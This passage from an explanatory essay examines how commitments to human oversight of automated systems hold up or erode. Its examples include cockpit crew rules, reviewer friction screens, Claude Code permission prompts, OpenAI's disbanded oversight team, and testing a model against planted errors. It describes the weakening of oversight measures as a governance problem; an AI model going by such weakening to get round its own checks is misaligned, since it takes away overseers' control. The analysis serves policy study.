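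People who faced one of these obstacles accepted fewer wrong suggestions, though they still accepted some. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The obstacles also helped people who enjoy hard thinking more than those who don't, so they may help least with reviewers who are already inclined to approve suggestions without checking them. A short experiment with a simulated AI can't show whether the effect lasts through months of routine work, or how people respond to the fluent arguments of a current language model.

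An obstacle like this is easy to remove. If it adds 20 seconds to each case and a reviewer handles 200 cases a day, it takes up 67 minutes, about a seventh of the working day. A manager can measure that lost time but may have no figure for the mistakes the obstacle prevents. Reviewers may also want it gone, as many Claude Code users did with permission prompts. No regulator or customer would notice if a company removed it in a software update.

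### Contracts, laws and promises

A union contract protects a human role more firmly, because the employer has to bargain before removing it. United's 737s kept a third person for 13 years this way. But a union can agree to give up the role, as Frontier's pilots did. Passengers, who had the most to lose if the third person made flying safer, took no part in either negotiation.

Legal minimums don't expire when a contract does, but legislators can change them. The EU postponed the AI Act's human oversight duties by at least a year, before any company had to comply with them.

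A company can change its own promises at any time. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024. Later that month, Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that, according to people familiar with the team's work, it had never received anything close to the promised amount. The promise was unusually specific, but outsiders could not measure whether OpenAI was keeping it. Meta pledged to strengthen its own team of moderation specialists without giving a number.

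The table compares the main kinds of commitment.

| Commitment | Who can withdraw it | Main cost | Can outsiders see a breach? | What happened under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two pilots by law (EU) | Legislators, on EASA's advice | A pilot's pay on every flight | Yes, at once | Held; decision postponed to 2030 |
| Conditions for flying certain Citations with one pilot | The FAA | Training and tests | Only by inspecting records | Widespread breaches; FAA ended the scheme |
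| Third 737 pilot by contract | Airline and union together | A third salary | Yes, at once | Lasted years, then ended by agreement |
| Advice to fly by hand | Each airline | Very little | No | FAA could not say how often pilots did it |
| Screens that make reviewers think first | Whoever controls the software | Reviewers' time and patience | Rarely | Tested in experiments, disliked by users |
| Company promises | The company | Staff or computing power | Rarely | OpenAI reportedly fell far short; Meta's record is disputed |

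### Does it take an outside enforcer?

Some people think companies keep such commitments only when an outsider enforces them. The two-pilot rule fits this view well. Airlines would like to save the second pilot's salary, and manufacturers would like to help them do it, but the law has prevented this.

But outside enforcement is not always enough. The FAA had authority over the Citation exemptions for 40 years before it examined them closely. Knight Capital was already subject to a federal rule on automatic limits when its software ran out of control.

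A commitment to keep people in charge can survive without a regulator if the company that breaks it also bears the damage. YouTube brought back its reviewers in 2020 after appeals had exposed the software's mistakes, though no law required it to. Most trading firms would probably want a kill function even if EU rules did not require one, because a firm that can't stop a faulty program loses its own money.

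When a broken commitment would harm other people, someone other than the company has to be able to see the breach and have a reason to object. A regulator can do this if it checks, and so can a union. The two-pilot rule has this protection because a copilot, the cabin crew and the pilots' union would all notice an empty seat. AI companies have few such observers. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI may notice broken promises, but they are there at the companies' invitation.

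### The price of a fixed role

There is also good evidence for the opposite complaint, that fixed human roles preserve cost and error once machines are better. Union contracts kept a third person in the 737 cockpit, though the 1981 task force could detect no benefit. The Claude Code experiment is a stronger example. A law requiring a person to approve every command would have protected the weaker check and ruled out the classifier, which was far better.

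Automation counts as better than a pilot only if it does the whole job better. An autopilot holds altitude more steadily than a person, but it can't tell that the captain is having a stroke. Rutten and colleagues conclude that an airliner with only one pilot would have to be able to fly almost entirely by itself, so that it could land safely if the pilot collapsed. The pilot would then mostly monitor the aircraft, a task people do badly, and the argument for cutting the crew to one would apply almost as well to removing the last pilot.

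The equal-safety rule is also stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Suppose removing a pilot saves $2,000 on a long flight and a crash costs $4 billion in lives and damage. On those invented figures, the savings would outweigh one extra crash in every 2.1 million flights, which would more than triple the 2022 rate of fatal accidents. The equal-safety rule would forbid that trade however much money it saved.

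An economist might call this wasteful, since the savings from a looser standard could prevent more deaths if spent on, say, safer roads. But airlines would have no duty to spend them that way, and the passengers bearing the extra risk might get only part of the savings in cheaper tickets. A looser standard would be easier to defend if the same people took the risk and received the benefit. Regulators already accept one for small aircraft, partly because fewer people would die in a crash.

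### When a commitment should end

Few commitments to human oversight state the conditions under which they would end. Without those conditions, supporters of keeping a person in charge can always ask for more proof that the machine is good enough, while anyone who wants to save money can declare it good enough at any time.

A useful commitment would specify what the person is there to do and how well a replacement must do it. The European study came close by using 90 seconds as the standard for detecting an incapacitated pilot. Some purposes can't be tested this way. For example, if a person hears appeals because people want a human to consider their case, no accuracy figure can justify removing that person, and the commitment should state this.

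The evidence should come from a period when the person is still in place, as EASA now proposes. A company that reviews software could let its model decide alongside the reviewers and plant known errors to compare the two. To be 95% confident that the model misses fewer than one serious error in 1,000, the company would need it to catch all of about 3,000 serious planted errors that are as hard to find as real ones. That is a lot of work, but far less than 13 million flights would take. Somebody who doesn't benefit from the savings should judge the results, and both sides should be able to see the data. Neither Airbus's planned systems nor the FAA's accident figures met that standard.

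The commitment should also state what would bring the person back, such as a rise in missed errors above an agreed level, and require that enough trained people stay available for that, as YouTube had in 2020. Finally, it should set a date for checking whether the arrangement still works. In 1984 the FAA said its exemption would produce useful data, but it set no deadline for reviewing the data.
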